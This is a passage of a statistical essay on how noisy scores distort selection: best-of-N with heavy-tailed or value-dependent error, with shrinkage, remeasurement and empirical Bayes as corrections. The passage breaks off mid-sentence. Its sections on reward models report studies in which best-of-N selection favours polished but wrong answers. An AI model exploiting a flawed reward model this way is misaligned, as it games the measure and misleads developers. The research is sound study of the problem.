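You can often tell from the options which tail is longer. Someone who buys shares with their own money can lose only what they paid but can gain many times that, so the right tail is longer. Someone who sells earthquake insurance can gain only the premiums but can lose far more, so the left tail is longer. An extremely attractive estimate then deserves suspicion.

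A spread that grows with |V| is harder to recognise, because a measure can be accurate on ordinary options, both positive and negative, and still misjudge extreme harms. Known disasters are the useful test cases, because they show how often the measure gave a high score to options that turned out very badly. If it never did, and its error is a modest percentage even for those cases, no realistic search will reach the limit in the bottom row of the table.

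## How much selection it takes for the limits to matter

The limits describe what happens as the threshold rises without bound, but real selection stops at a finite point. A committee reads 50 grant proposals, and an AI developer might have a model write 1,000 answers to one question. Best-of-N describes the amount of selection by the number of options, N. It keeps the top scorer of N random draws, which is similar to setting a threshold that about one option in N passes.

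Only some limits can be reached with an N that people use. In the earlier example, where options are worth −2 or +1, an option scoring above about 4.4 is more likely to be bad than good. The winner's average value is about 0.6 with 10 draws, 0.3 with 100 and −0.4 with 1,000. Soon after 1,000 draws, it falls below −0.5, the average value of a random pick. Someone who never draws more than 20 options can ignore the limit of −2.

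### Lognormal values and error

Suppose log V and log M are both standard normal, so that τ = s = 1 and an option with score u is worth 1.284 × √u on average. All that remains is to find how high the top score is likely to be. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the integral for the expected largest of N standard normal draws:

N × ∫ x Φ(x)^(N−1) φ(x) dx,

where φ is the normal density and Φ(x) the chance of a draw below x. Replacing the first x with e^(√2·x) gives the average top score. Replacing it with 1.284 × e^(x/√2) gives the average true value behind that score, and e^x gives the true value of the best option among the N.

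| N | Score of the pick | True value of the pick | True value of the best option available | Pick as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.0 | 4.18 | 5.62 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 113 | 13.1 | 27.4 | 48% |
| 100,000 | 536 | 29.1 | 83.5 | 35% |

An option picked at random is worth 1.65 on average. Picking the highest-scoring option from even ten draws gives 2.5 times that value, and picking from 100,000 gives nearly 18 times. The score overstates the pick's value threefold at N = 10 and eighteenfold at N = 100,000. The pick also falls further behind the best available option as N grows.

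Improving the pick soon takes many more draws. The largest of N normal draws grows about as fast as √(2 log N), so the pick's value grows roughly as e^(√(log N)), which is slower than any positive power of N. Doubling the 29.1 in the last row would take about 15 million draws, 150 times as many as in that row.

For other values of τ and s, the top scorer is worth roughly the best available value raised to the power √ρ, where ρ is the share of the variance in log scores that comes from true value. In the case above, √ρ is 0.71. If the error were 20 percent (s = 0.2), √ρ would be 0.98, and the top scorer among 100,000 options would be worth about 78 on average, close to the best option's 83.5.

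### Which scores decide the outcome

Gui and colleagues ask two things about best-of-N: whether the winner's true value can fall as N grows, and if so, at what N. To answer both, they replace each score with its rank. Let Q(u) be the average true value of options whose score beats a fraction u of all scores. The winner's average value is then

∫ Q(u) × N u^(N−1) du, taken from 0 to 1.

The weight N u^(N−1) concentrates near u = 1 as N grows. With 64 draws, nearly half of all winners come from the top 1 percent of scores.

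An extra draw changes the result only if it beats the current leader, and the leader among N draws is usually near the quantile 1 − 1/N. The next draw therefore helps if Q is rising there and hurts if Q is falling. Gui and colleagues prove that the winner's average value, as a function of N, has no more turning points than Q. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, you can stop once an extra draw no longer helps on average, because no later draw will help either.

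With heavy-tailed error, more selection can stop helping at a surprisingly small N. Suppose answers are right or wrong with equal chance and the error is an independent Student-t variable. The best N is 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three, and between 22 and 24 with five. Tripling the size of the error barely changes these numbers, because the best N depends on the shape of the tail. The size of the error mostly affects how much selection helps at that N.

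The same argument limits what a trial run can reveal. If two measures agree everywhere except in the top fraction δ of scores, the average values of their winners differ by at most

(highest value − lowest value) × (1 − (1 − δ)^N).

If a defect affects only the top 0.1 percent of answers, the chance that a sample includes at least one of them is 3 percent at N = 32 and 63 percent at N = 1,000. A developer who tests a measure with 32 answers per question may therefore see steady improvement, yet lose most of the gain when using it with 1,000. Testing at one N cannot rule out a downturn at a larger N.

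### Simulated errors

Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-N up to N = 512, with values spread evenly between −√3 and √3, so that a random pick is worth 0 on average. They tried errors of several shapes, scaling each to give correlations between score and value from 0.5 to 0.95. They simulated 20,000 sets of options for each setting.

With normal error that was independent of value, the winner kept improving up to N = 512. With Student-t errors of 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the winner got worse past some N in all 24 runs. At 2.5 degrees of freedom, the heaviest tail, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the best N only from 12 to 32 and reduced the loss beyond it from 0.50 to 0.30. Theory also predicts an eventual decline with 30 degrees of freedom, but none appeared. The gain from selection there fades in proportion to N^(−1/30), which is still 0.81 at N = 512.

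Twelve further runs tested their theorem that hard selection ends at the value with the noisiest scores. The noise was normal, with a spread proportional to e^(v/√3) in six runs and e^(−v/√3) in the other six, making it about 7.4 times as wide at one end of the range as at the other. When the best options had the noisiest scores, the winner's value was highest at N = 512 in all six runs. When the worst options had the noisiest scores, the results depended on how good the measure was overall.

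| Correlation of score and value | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 and 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best N when the worst options are noisiest | 4 | 6 | 12 | 32 | no clear decline by 512 |

The loss in the winner's value between the best N and N = 512 ranged from 1.94 at the lowest correlation to 0.60 at a correlation of 0.8. No option is worth more than 1.73, so a loss of 1.94 leaves the winner worse than a random pick. At a correlation of 0.8, drawing more than 32 options made the winner worse even though the score put 83 percent of pairs in the right order, which most people would take as a sign of a good measure.

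The runs with proportional error and symmetric values, described earlier, showed no such harm. When values were 0 or 1 instead, the results levelled off before the end. An option worth 0 always scores exactly 0, so any positive score must belong to an option worth 1, and a few draws are enough to find one.

### Real reward models

Developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, using pairs that people have already compared. Gui and colleagues tested such models on questions whose answers a program can check, so the true value is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

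In the researchers' own experiment, the language model Qwen2.5-7B wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems and 1,319 school mathematics problems. Four reward models scored every answer twice, once with the question and once without it. Only one of the 16 combinations of reward model, problem set and input format showed a clear decline. When the Tulu-3 reward model scored answers to the competition problems without the question, correctness peaked at N = 4 and fell 6 percentage points by N = 256. The clear decline disappeared when the researchers put a fixed placeholder where the question would have been, so the unusual format of the input may have contributed to it.

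They also used PPE, a public collection with 32 answers per question, written by four language models released in 2024. It covers mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, instruction following and Python programming. Thirteen reward models on these five tasks give 65 combinations. For each combination, the researchers calculated a warning signal by subtracting the share of right answers among all 32 from the share among the four top scorers. A negative signal means that the top scorers are right less often than answers picked at random. Six combinations had a negative signal, all of them in programming.

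| Reward model, on programming | Right answer scores higher than wrong one | Warning signal, in points | Best N | Points lost by N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

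When the best N is 1, any selection does harm on average. In these four cases the reward model ranks right programs above wrong ones less often than chance would, so the error affects the whole ranking and not only the extreme scores. Kwa and colleagues had found that Starling-7B's scores were roughly normal on chat texts, so light-tailed scores evidently give little protection when the reward model tends to score wrong answers above right ones.

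The highest-scoring wrong programs looked polished. They were about 13 percent longer than other wrong programs and more likely to be valid Python and to document the function they defined, but less likely to include examples or checks. These differences don't prove that polish caused the high scores.

The researchers then tested whether the signal could predict when a maximum N would help. They used half of the questions to calculate the signal and choose the maximum, and the other half to check whether that maximum helped. Repeating this with the halves swapped gave 130 tests in total. The maximum clearly helped in nine, eight of them in programming. When a test where it helped is paired with one where it didn't, the signal indicates a higher risk for the test where it helped 98.3 percent of the time.

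Ordinary ranking accuracy does almost as well, at 97.2 percent, and the difference could easily be chance. The signal is also a poor predictor of how much a maximum will help, since its rank correlation with the gain was only 0.25. Where the signal was negative, keeping to the maximum added 9.2 percentage points on average. A softer rule, which picks at random but favours high scorers, added almost the same amount. Two of the six gains, for Skywork-Llama-8B and InternLM2-1.8B, were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

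A forecast based only on the spread of the top scores, calculated without knowing which answers were right, did worse than a coin toss (35.5 percent against 50 percent). This agrees with the earlier shuffled examples, where the same errors led to opposite results depending on which options received them.

The signal also depends on which model wrote the answers. For Eurus-7B on programming, it was +13.0 points for answers by Llama 3 8B and −12.7 for answers by Claude 3 Haiku. In the other five cases in the table, the signal also changed sign between language models. A maximum N that is safe for one model's answers may therefore be far too high for another's.

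I don't think these results are evidence for or against an error that grows with value in real reward models. The tests on real answers measured whether many of the top-scoring answers were wrong, which can happen for several reasons, and did not estimate the error's spread at each level of quality. Only the simulations tested the effect of unequal spreads. The public data also have only 32 answers per question, so they can't be used to test selection among thousands.

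Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) develop a similar theory in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. In their theory, wrong answers with normally distributed scores can win despite a lower average because their scores have a larger variance. Even when selection works, it can improve slowly as N grows. A perfect checker fails only if all N answers are wrong, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially with N. Yano and colleagues show that with an imperfect reward model, the chance of picking a wrong answer may shrink only as a power of N. They also propose their own warning signal, and their tests on real reward model scores were consistent with the theory.

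### Less noise at the same selection rate

Since extra draws yield so little, a better measure might do more, but some of the earlier examples cast doubt on this. In selecting the top one in a million, noise that grew with the value gave better results than constant noise, even though it was much larger for the best options. Some noise may therefore be helpful, and removing it could make selection worse.

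In *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, Lu and Smits (2026) write the score as V + αε, where ε is an error that can depend on V in any way and α sets its scale. They prove that if α is reduced and the threshold is adjusted so that the same share of options passes, the share of selected options that exceed any given standard of quality stays the same or rises. The selected mean therefore never falls.

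The proof compares how much luck each option needs. An option worth v passes a threshold t if

ε > (t − v)/α.

When α shrinks and t adjusts, there is a crossover value. Options worth less than this value need a larger ε to pass than they did before, so fewer of them pass, while options worth more need a smaller ε, so more of them pass. This holds for any distribution of ε at each value, because the comparison keeps v fixed. Since the total number of places is fixed, better options take the places that worse ones lose.

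The result also covers percentage errors. On the log scale, the score is log V + log M, and shrinking log M means reducing α. A group with more high values of log V also has more high values of V. The result also extends to best-of-N. Picking the top scorer of N is equivalent to picking at random from the top fraction p of the population, where p is random and averages 2/(N + 1). The distribution of p doesn't depend on the measure, so a reduction in noise that helps for every fixed p also helps best-of-N.

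In the lognormal example, halving s from 1 to 0.5 raises the average value of the best-scoring option among 1,000 from 13.1 to about 21. With the original noise, it would take about 14,000 options to do as well. Whether it is easier to halve the noise or to draw 14 times as many options depends on the case, but the two are worth comparing before drawing more.

An error that rises with value can thus do less harm than another kind of error, but scaling it down never makes selection worse. In the example with one option in a million, shrinking the v² noise would raise the selected mean from 4.1 towards the 5.1 of a perfect measure. Replacing it with constant noise would lower the mean to 3.6, but the theorem doesn't cover that change because it alters how the error depends on value.

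Changing the shape of the error can even make added noise useful. The economists David Lagziel and Ehud Lehrer call this a lucky coin toss in *A Comparison of Noisy Signals in Screening* (2019), which they later published as *Screening Dominance* (2022). In their example, an editor accepts half of all papers, using noisy grades that confuse two groups:

| Share of papers | True grade | Noisy grade |
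|---|---|---|
| 18% | A | A |
| 32% | B+ | A− |
| 32% | A− | B+ |
| 18% | B | B |

The editor accepts every paper graded A− or higher, so the accepted papers are all the A papers and all the B+ papers. If a separate coin toss then moves each paper's noisy grade up or down by one step, the top half still contains all the A papers, but A− papers replace half of the B+ papers, so the average quality rises.

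The coin works because the original grades were misleading and the editor insisted on a threshold. An editor who understood the grades would accept the papers marked B+ and reject those marked A−. Lagziel and Lehrer prove that extra noise can never help someone who uses the scores optimally. For independent errors and threshold selection, they also give a test of when one error is better than another for every population and selection rate. The gap between any two percentiles of the better error must be no larger than the gap between the same two percentiles of the other, which a smaller standard deviation does not guarantee.

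### A fixed score as the bar

Many institutions accept everyone who reaches a pass mark, so the number accepted depends on the noise. This makes comparisons between measures easy to misread. In the lognormal example with s = 1, about one option in 1,800 scores at least 100. Without error, only about one in 490,000 would, so the same pass mark is far more selective.

With a fixed bar, more noise can raise the selected mean. Suppose half of all options are worth 1, half are worth 3, and the bar is 0.5. Without error, everything passes and the mean is 2. With an error of +1 or −1, equally likely, half of the options worth 1 fail, all those worth 3 still pass, and the mean rises to 2.33. This is not an improvement, because the error only removed options whose true value was above the bar.

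Lu and Smits recommend looking at the total value above the bar, E[(V − t) × (1 if selected, 0 if not)]. Every option wrongly accepted or rejected reduces this total by its distance from the bar. Scaling up an error can move an option to the wrong side of the bar but never back to the right side, so more noise never increases the total. In the example, the total falls from 1.5 to 1.375 per option.

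For normal values and independent normal error, they calculate that noise can raise the mean only if the bar is so low that more than about 80 percent of options would pass if there were no error. If value and error are positively correlated, the figure is 50 percent. People who select only a small share of options are far from either case. If the correlation is negative, however, some noise makes the scores less spread out, so fewer options reach a high bar and the mean at first rises.

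Raising the bar can lower the average true value of what is selected, even when the error is independent and small. *A Bias of Screening* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2019) gives an example with academic papers, of which 10 percent deserve a C+, 40 percent a B−, 40 percent a B+ and 10 percent an A−. Referees grade 80 percent of papers correctly, 10 percent two steps too high and 10 percent two steps too low. If a journal publishes only papers graded A or higher, it accepts 5 percent of papers, and four fifths of those are overrated B+ papers. If it lowers the bar to A−, it accepts 13 percent, and the average quality rises because about 70 percent of those deserve an A−.

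Lagziel and Lehrer prove a finite, bounded relative of catastrophic Goodhart. For any bounded values, some independent, symmetric error makes selection nearly perfect at one bar and no better than random choice at a higher one. For example, suppose values are uniform between 0 and 1, and the score is exact 999 times in 1,000 and off by +1 or −1 otherwise. Options scoring at least 0.9 are worth 0.95 on average. Options scoring at least 1 are worth 0.5 on average, because they all reached that score through an error of +1. Raising the bar from 1 towards 2 improves the average again, because the remaining options are all overrated by the same amount, so the best of them score highest.

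*Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity imply a bias of screening* (Heinsalu, 2019) extends the result to exponentially and Pareto-distributed values, which have no upper bound. But the selected mean cannot fall by more than the difference between the largest and smallest possible errors, and it cannot fall at all if a higher score is always better evidence of a higher value, as with independent normal error.

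### How high can the winning score go?

The winning score also has a limit for each N, which depends on its tail. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study scores with sub-Weibull tails, meaning that for some positive K and θ,

P(|U| ≥ x) ≤ 2 exp(−(x/K)^θ).

Normal tails have θ = 2 and exponential tails have θ = 1, while tails with θ below 1 can be heavy. The expected score of the best of n draws provably exceeds the average score by at most an amount of order (log n)^(1/θ). Going from 1,000 draws to a million doubles log n, which multiplies this bound by about 1.4 for normal tails and by 4 for θ = ½.

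The theorem doesn't cover lognormal scores because their tails are too heavy. When log U has a standard deviation of 1, the tail falls roughly as exp(−(log x)²/2), which eventually exceeds exp(−(x/K)^θ) for every θ above zero. A larger standard deviation makes the tail heavier. With τ = s = 1, the winning score grows roughly as e^(2√(log N)), faster than any power of log N.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that best-of-N avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart under sub-Weibull rewards. Their bound applies to the score that selection maximises, so the conclusion is too reassuring if one cares about true value. In the simulations where the worst options had the noisiest scores, values were bounded and noise was normal, so the scores satisfied the sub-Weibull condition with θ = 2. The winner was still worse than a random pick, since even a modest score can be badly wrong.

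For reward models, the amount of training data sets a further limit, this time on true value. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, assume that the true values of possible answers are independent normals with standard deviation σ, and that the developer learns about them only from M comparisons between pairs. If a fraction p of all possible answers is relevant to a given question, the gain over a random pick is at most

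σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K measures how far selection moves the choice of answers from the original distribution. For best-of-N, K is at most log N. The two terms balance when N is about 1 + 2pM, and beyond that point the data are the tighter limit.

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1 percent, that happens at about 6,000 draws, where the bound is 4.2σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise the bound only to 4.7σ. This is because the developer can't tell apart answers that appear in no comparison, so it can choose well only among those that do appear, and the best of that group improves slowly as the group grows.

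Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth by using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and training much smaller reward models on its preferences. A formula of this form explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the gains, including those from best-of-N. But the large model supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so the test leaves out any errors that human judges would make.

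## Estimating the spread from data and correcting the estimates

The earlier examples took σ(V) as given, but in practice someone has to estimate it. One score per option isn't enough, because widely scattered scores could come from options that differ a lot or from a very noisy measure. The simplest remedy is to measure some options twice.

### Measuring options twice

If U₁ and U₂ are independent measurements of the same option, their difference contains only the two errors, because the true value cancels. The variances of the errors add, so the difference has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single error. *Repeatability of Blood Gas Parameters*, a study of critically ill patients, uses this relation to calculate measurement error from pairs of readings. The estimated spread at a given level of value is the square root of half the average squared difference between U₁ and U₂ for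 options near that level.

The blood gas study also uses a rank correlation to check whether the differences are related to the size of the measurement. A test for growing spread should use the absolute differences, because when errors grow equally in both directions, the signed differences average zero at every level and may show no correlation.

The next step is to fit a line to the logarithms,

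log σ(V) = a + b log V.

A slope b of 0 means constant error and a slope of 1 means proportional error. A slope of ½ is typical of counts and small percentages, because the chance variation in a count grows with its square root. The relationship may also curve, as it does in the table, where the error has a fixed part of 2 and a proportional part of 20 percent, so that σ(V)² = 4 + 0.04V².

| True value | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
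|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error spread | 2.0 | 2.8 | 20 | 200 |
| Slope from the previous column | | 0.15 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

Someone with data only up to 100 who fitted a single line to the first three columns would find a slope of 0.5. At a value of 1,000, that line predicts a spread of 49, a quarter of the correct figure. The top of the range is therefore worth examining separately, because hard selection draws its options from there.

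Taking logarithms of the scores gives a further check, because if the error is proportional to the value, the differences between the logarithms have the same spread at every level. In the table, the spread falls from 200 percent of the value at 1 to 28 percent at 10, then stays near 20 percent from 100 upwards. Logarithms would therefore even out the errors of the high-value options but exaggerate those of the low-value ones.

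How many pairs does this take? A single pair gives a very rough estimate of an option's spread. With normal errors, the logarithm of the absolute difference has a standard deviation of 1.11 even when every option has the same spread. With n pairs, the standard error of the slope is therefore about

1.11 / (√n × SD(log V)).

If the logarithms of the true values have a standard deviation of 1, the slope estimated from 100 pairs has a standard error of 0.11, which is small enough to distinguish a slope of 0 from a slope of 1 easily. If the true values all lie within a factor of two of each other, the standard error is about 0.55, and 100 pairs barely distinguish the two slopes. Remeasuring options from across the whole range therefore helps more than remeasuring many similar ones.

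A formal comparison of error models can use the likelihood. With normal errors, each pair contributes

−log σ(v) − (u₁ − u₂)² / (4σ(v)²),

and one adds this up over all pairs for a constant spread, a proportional spread and a mixture of the two. A higher total means a better fit, though the mixture has an extra parameter and so should have to win by a clear margin.

Repeated measurements reveal only the errors that change from one measurement to the next. A reward model usually gives the same text the same score every time, so scoring it twice would suggest no error. Nutrition researchers face a milder version of this problem when they ask people what they eat. *Validity of Absolute Intake and Nutrient Density of Protein, Potassium, and Sodium* models a person's reported intake as the sum of a constant, a multiple of the true intake, a bias specific to that person and a random error. If someone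 always forgets to mention snacks, that omission cancels when the researchers subtract one of the person's reports from another.

The remedy is to compare the measure with a better standard. The nutrition study compared the reports of 69 people with biological measurements that it assumed to be unbiased, such as the protein, sodium and potassium in their urine, and had duplicate measurements for 29 of them. But its model assumes that the random error has the same variance at every intake, which is the assumption in question here. *Using surrogate biomarkers to improve measurement error models in nutritional epidemiology* makes a similar assumption and lists it as a limitation, since it seems plausible that some people's reports vary more than others'.

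### Plotting the error against the score

Even when a better standard is available for measuring each option's error, plotting that error against the option's score can make a constant spread look like a rising one, because the score contains the error.

Suppose the true value V and the error X are independent and both standard normal, and the score is their sum. The absolute error averages 0.56 among options that score 0 and 2.0 among options that score 4, because on average half of a score is error. A plot of error against score would therefore show errors about 3.5 times as large at the higher score, although the error has a standard deviation of 1 for every option. Plotting the errors against the better measure avoids this problem.

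Medical researchers often use a Bland–Altman plot, which shows the difference between two measurements against their average. This works when both have normal errors with equal variance, because the difference between the errors is then independent of their sum. But if one measurement is nearly perfect, the average still contains half of the other's error. In the standard normal example, the differences would rise with the average at a slope of 0.4, even though they are unrelated to the true value. *The Bland-Altman method should not be used when one of the two measurement methods has negligible measurement errors* recommends plotting against the precise method instead. If neither method is precise and their error variances are unequal or change with the true value, it recommends repeating at least one of the measurements.

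Skewed errors can make the spread appear to grow with the average even when the two measurements are equally noisy, because a large positive error in either one raises both the difference and the average. One solution is to measure each option three times and plot the difference between two of the measurements against the third. The third measurement's error is unrelated to the other two, so if the difference tends to be larger where the third measurement is higher, the cause must lie in the options themselves.

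The drawback is a flatter slope, because the horizontal axis is now noisy. If log V and log M are both standard normal, a true slope of 1 appears as 0.5. Dividing the observed slope by the correlation between the logarithms of two measurements, also 0.5 here, recovers the true slope.

### Why the middle of the data reveals little about the tail

An estimate of the spread describes typical errors, but hard selection depends on rare ones. The next table compares normal errors to Student-t errors with five degrees of freedom, which have power-law tails. The middle half of the errors spans the same range in both distributions.

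| Share of errors above the figure | 1 in 4 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.73 | 1.38 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5.1 |
| Student-t | 0.73 | 1.48 | 3.4 | 5.9 | 24.8 |

A hundred measurements would contain only about one error from the top 1 percent, so it would be hard to use them to distinguish normal noise from Student-t noise. Yet when error is independent of value, stricter selection keeps raising the expected true value under normal noise but can become useless under Student-t noise. Percentage errors pose the same difficulty, because a lognormal factor and a power-law factor can look alike over most of their range.

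If an error of a given size never occurs in n measurements, its probability could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. Someone who plans to pick the best of 1,000 options should worry about errors that occur once in 1,000 measurements. Ruling out a dangerous error at that frequency would take about 3,000 measurements in which it never occurred.

It is often cheaper to remeasure the winners. If the new errors average zero and are independent of the old ones, then

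E[U₂ | U₁ ≥ t] = E[V | U₁ ≥ t].

The average second score of the options that passed estimates their mean true value without assuming anything about the spread or the tail. If that average stops rising as the threshold increases, harder selection has stopped helping. This works only up to the highest threshold that leaves enough options to remeasure.

### Laboratory measurements

Measurement errors that grow with the level being measured are common in laboratory work. *A comparison between two glucose measurement methods in beef steers* compared a handheld glucose meter with a laboratory assay on 130 blood samples from 13 steers. The two methods had a correlation of 0.95, and a t-test found no systematic difference between them (P = 0.40). A plot of the differences against the averages had a funnel shape, with more scatter at high glucose levels, which the correlation and t-test didn't reveal,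 and the researchers took logarithms. Because the plot compares two methods, it doesn't show which of them becomes noisier.

*Repeatability of Taste Recognition Threshold Measurements with QUEST and Quick Yes–No* had people repeat the same taste tests in a later session. One of the results was each person's false-alarm rate, meaning how often they reported a taste that wasn't there. The difference between sessions changed with the average of the two, so the researchers took logarithms to base 10 and then converted the limits of agreement back to the original scale. A limit of y on the log scale becomes

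2M(10^y − 1) / (10^y + 1),

where M is the average of the two sessions. For example, y = 0.3 means that one session's figure is twice the other's, which makes the difference two thirds of their average. On the original scale, the limits are straight lines that fan out from zero, as with proportional error.

Both studies based their use of logarithms on a plot. Neither formally compared proportional error with constant error, or with an intermediate rule such as a spread that grows with the square root of the value. The studies are good evidence that the spread was not constant, but weaker evidence that it was proportional.

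Taking logarithms doesn't always help. *Smartwatch-Based Blood Pressure Measurement Demonstrates Insufficient Accuracy* compared a watch with a standard 24-hour monitor and found that the error was related to blood pressure both before and after taking logarithms. The researchers fitted a line to the differences. For systolic pressure it was −76.4 + 0.56 × the average of the two readings, which gives −9 mmHg at an average of 120 and +13 at 160. The mean difference was only about −2 because errors in opposite directions cancelled. This trend is in the average error, so correcting for a growing spread would be the wrong correction.

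The top of the range may also behave differently from the rest. *Performance of an Optimized Paper-Based Test for Rapid Visual Measurement* assessed a cheap paper test for a liver enzyme. The test was not reliably linear above 250 units per litre in fingerstick samples, so the researchers excluded pairs with a reading above 250 from their analysis of the differences. That was sensible for describing the test's ordinary accuracy, but someone looking for the patients with the highest levels would need to know about the excluded pairs.

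### Do the errors of trials grow with the effect?

Neyman's post about the 2,000 health interventions led to a dispute over whether proportional error is realistic for trials. Neyman thought it "not crazy" to guess that a result's standard error (the standard deviation of its error) is proportional to the size of the effect. If so, and beliefs about the effect follow a power law, beliefs about the standard error do too.

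A critic replied that a trial's result is an average over many participants, so by the central limit theorem its noise is close to normal, and the noise shrinks as the trial grows. The critic also saw no reason for the noise to differ much between interventions. It comes from such things as who happens to join the trial and how they respond, which vary about as much in one trial as in another. But the best interventions are orders of magnitude better than the average one. If an intervention is ten standard deviations better than the mean, normal noise hardly affects the estimate of its quality.

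Neyman accepted that researchers can estimate the standard error well for a clean experiment on a representative sample, but thought that real-world studies seldom meet those conditions.

The critic is right about sampling noise. Suppose a trial has 1,000 people in each arm, the outcome has a standard deviation of 1 without treatment, and the treatment helps half of the people who receive it and does nothing for the rest. The standard error is 0.045 if the average effect is 0.1 and 0.055 if the average effect is 1. A tenfold increase in the effect therefore raises the standard error by only 22 percent, so the slope of the log standard error against the log effect is about 0.09.

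A ministry that compares programmes by cost-effectiveness multiplies the trial result by other uncertain figures, such as how long the benefits will last and what the programme will cost, and these add a proportional error. A larger trial reduces only the fixed part of the error, so the error that remains is more nearly proportional.

This also limits the critic's point about outstanding interventions. If the other figures add an error of 30 percent, an intervention worth 10 has an error of at least 3, even after a perfect trial. A logarithmic scale suits cost-effectiveness estimates. The critic saw no reason for anyone to use one, but said that "all bets are off" if the noise is on such a scale.

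### Shrinkage

An estimate of the spread makes it possible to correct the scores. Shrinkage pulls each score towards the average, and pulls noisier scores further. For normal values (mean m, variance τ²) and normal noise (standard deviation σ), the earlier formula for regression to the mean becomes

adjusted value = m + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (u − m).

We can estimate all of these quantities from repeated measurements. The average score estimates m. The covariance between two measurements of the same options estimates τ², because the measurements share the true value but have independent errors.

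The formula assumes that the spread is the same for every option. Suppose V is standard normal and the spread equals |V|. The best straight line then estimates V as half the score, which is 5 for a score of 10, but the correct expected value is 2.94. The true curve bends, and a straight line is most wrong at the scores that hard selection picks out. Remeasuring works here too, because among options whose first score is near u, the average second score estimates E[V | U = u] whatever the shape of the curve.

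When the same curve applies to every option and rises throughout, the correction changes the estimates but not their order. This happens with lognormal values and lognormal error, where the correction raises every score to the same power and multiplies it by the same constant. The ministry would fund the same programmes with or without the correction, but it would have a much better idea of what it was getting. In the earlier lognormal example, the top scorer among 1,000 options had an average score of 113 and an average true value of 13, so paying 20 for it would be a mistake.

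When some options are known to have noisier measurements than others, each kind has its own curve relating score to expected value, so ranking by expected value can give a different order from ranking by score. Suppose log V is standard normal. An option that scores 100 on a measure with s = 1 has an expected value of 12.8. An option that scores only 14 on a more accurate measure, with s = 0.2, has the same expected value. Ranking both kinds together by raw score would favour the noisier ones for no good reason.

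### Neyman's two groups

Neyman works through such a case with normal distributions. The ministry runs 1,000 trials with a noise standard deviation of 1 and another 1,000, on more complicated programmes, with a noise standard deviation of 3. True quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The ministry can fund ten programmes.

The highest scores nearly all come from the noisier trials, more than 20 of which score above 6. Shrinkage halves the scores in the quieter group and divides those in the noisier group by ten. The adjusted values then have a standard deviation of 0.71 in the quieter group and 0.32 in the noisier group, so the top ten programmes almost certainly all come from the quieter group, and the money spent on the noisier trials did not help to choose them.

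Now suppose that programmes in the noisier group are on average one standard deviation better than those in the quieter group, so a typical one would be at the quieter group's 84th percentile. The noisier group's scores now shrink towards 1, so a score of u becomes 1 + 0.1 × (u − 1). The table tracks the top scorer in each group.

| | Quieter group | Noisier group |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 0 | 1 |
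| Standard deviation of the noise | 1 | 3 |
| Average score of the top scorer | 4.6 | 11.2 |
| Expected quality at that score | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Average quality of the best programme | 3.2 | 4.2 |

The programme with the highest adjusted value comes from the less noisy group about 85 percent of the time. The best programme is probably in the noisier group, but the trials there are too noisy to identify it. When a programme there scores 11.2, the ministry expects its true value to be only one unit above the group's average.

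The result depends on having many programmes to choose from. With 1,000 in each group, the less noisy trials can reveal a programme far enough above average to overcome a disadvantage of one unit. If each group had fewer than about 100, the best-looking programme would more often come from the noisier group.

The ministry must also shrink each group towards its own average. Suppose it ignores the groups' difference in quality and shrinks all scores towards the overall average of 0.5, using the overall variance of 1.25. A noisy programme with a typical score of 1 then gets an adjusted value of 0.56, although its expected quality is 1. The adjusted values of the two top scorers become 2.8 and 1.8, so the quieter group's lead grows from about 0.3 to about 1.

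### When a noisy estimate is itself a good sign

Jiafeng Chen, an economist at Stanford, found this mistake in widely used methods. Many researchers estimate something for thousands of schools, hospitals or neighbourhoods and then shrink the results, using the average and variance from the data. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes. Chen explains in *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (*Econometrica*, 2026) that the usual versions assume an estimate's standard error is unrelated to the true value.

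The main example is the Opportunity Atlas, which uses American census data to estimate how children from poor families in each neighbourhood fare as adults. One of its measures is the chance that a Black child whose parents are at the 25th percentile of income will reach the top fifth. Neighbourhoods with few poor Black families provide less data, so their estimates are noisier, and they also tend to be less poor and to offer more mobility. The spread of the error therefore rises with the true value.

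Standard shrinkage pulls the noisiest estimates furthest towards the average, which is too low for them, so it underrates many of the best neighbourhoods. Researchers often make this worse by giving precise estimates more weight when they calculate the average. This weighting is efficient if precision is unrelated to value, but here it moves the average towards the neighbourhoods with the least mobility.

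Chen illustrates the problem with one neighbourhood in Englewood, New Jersey, and one in Richmond, California. The estimate for Richmond is about five percentage points higher. Neighbourhoods with standard errors like Richmond's also do about five points better, on average, than those with standard errors like Englewood's. Both differences are large compared with the standard deviation of true values across all neighbourhoods, which is only 3.7 points. Both suggest that Richmond should rank higher, but standard shrinkage ranks Englewood higher because Richmond's estimate is noisier.

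Chen's method, called CLOSE, lets the distribution of true values shift and stretch with the standard error:

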